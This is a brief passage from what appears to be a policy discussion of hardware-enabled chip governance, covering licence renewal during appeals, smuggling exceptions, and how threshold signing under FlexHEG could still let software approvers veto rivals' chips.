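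A right of appeal would be of little use if the chips stopped working before anyone reached a decision. The law could require the regulator to keep renewing licences during an appeal, perhaps for up to 30 days. A smuggler would also get those 30 days, so the regulator might make an exception if inspectors had found chips in a prohibited country.

Under FlexHEG, threshold signing would stop the manufacturer from approving software on its own, but the manufacturer might still issue the keys. The parties that approve software could also gain the kind of power over one another that a vendor has. If one of them used a veto to shut down its rivals' chips, the rivals might have no higher authority to appeal to.
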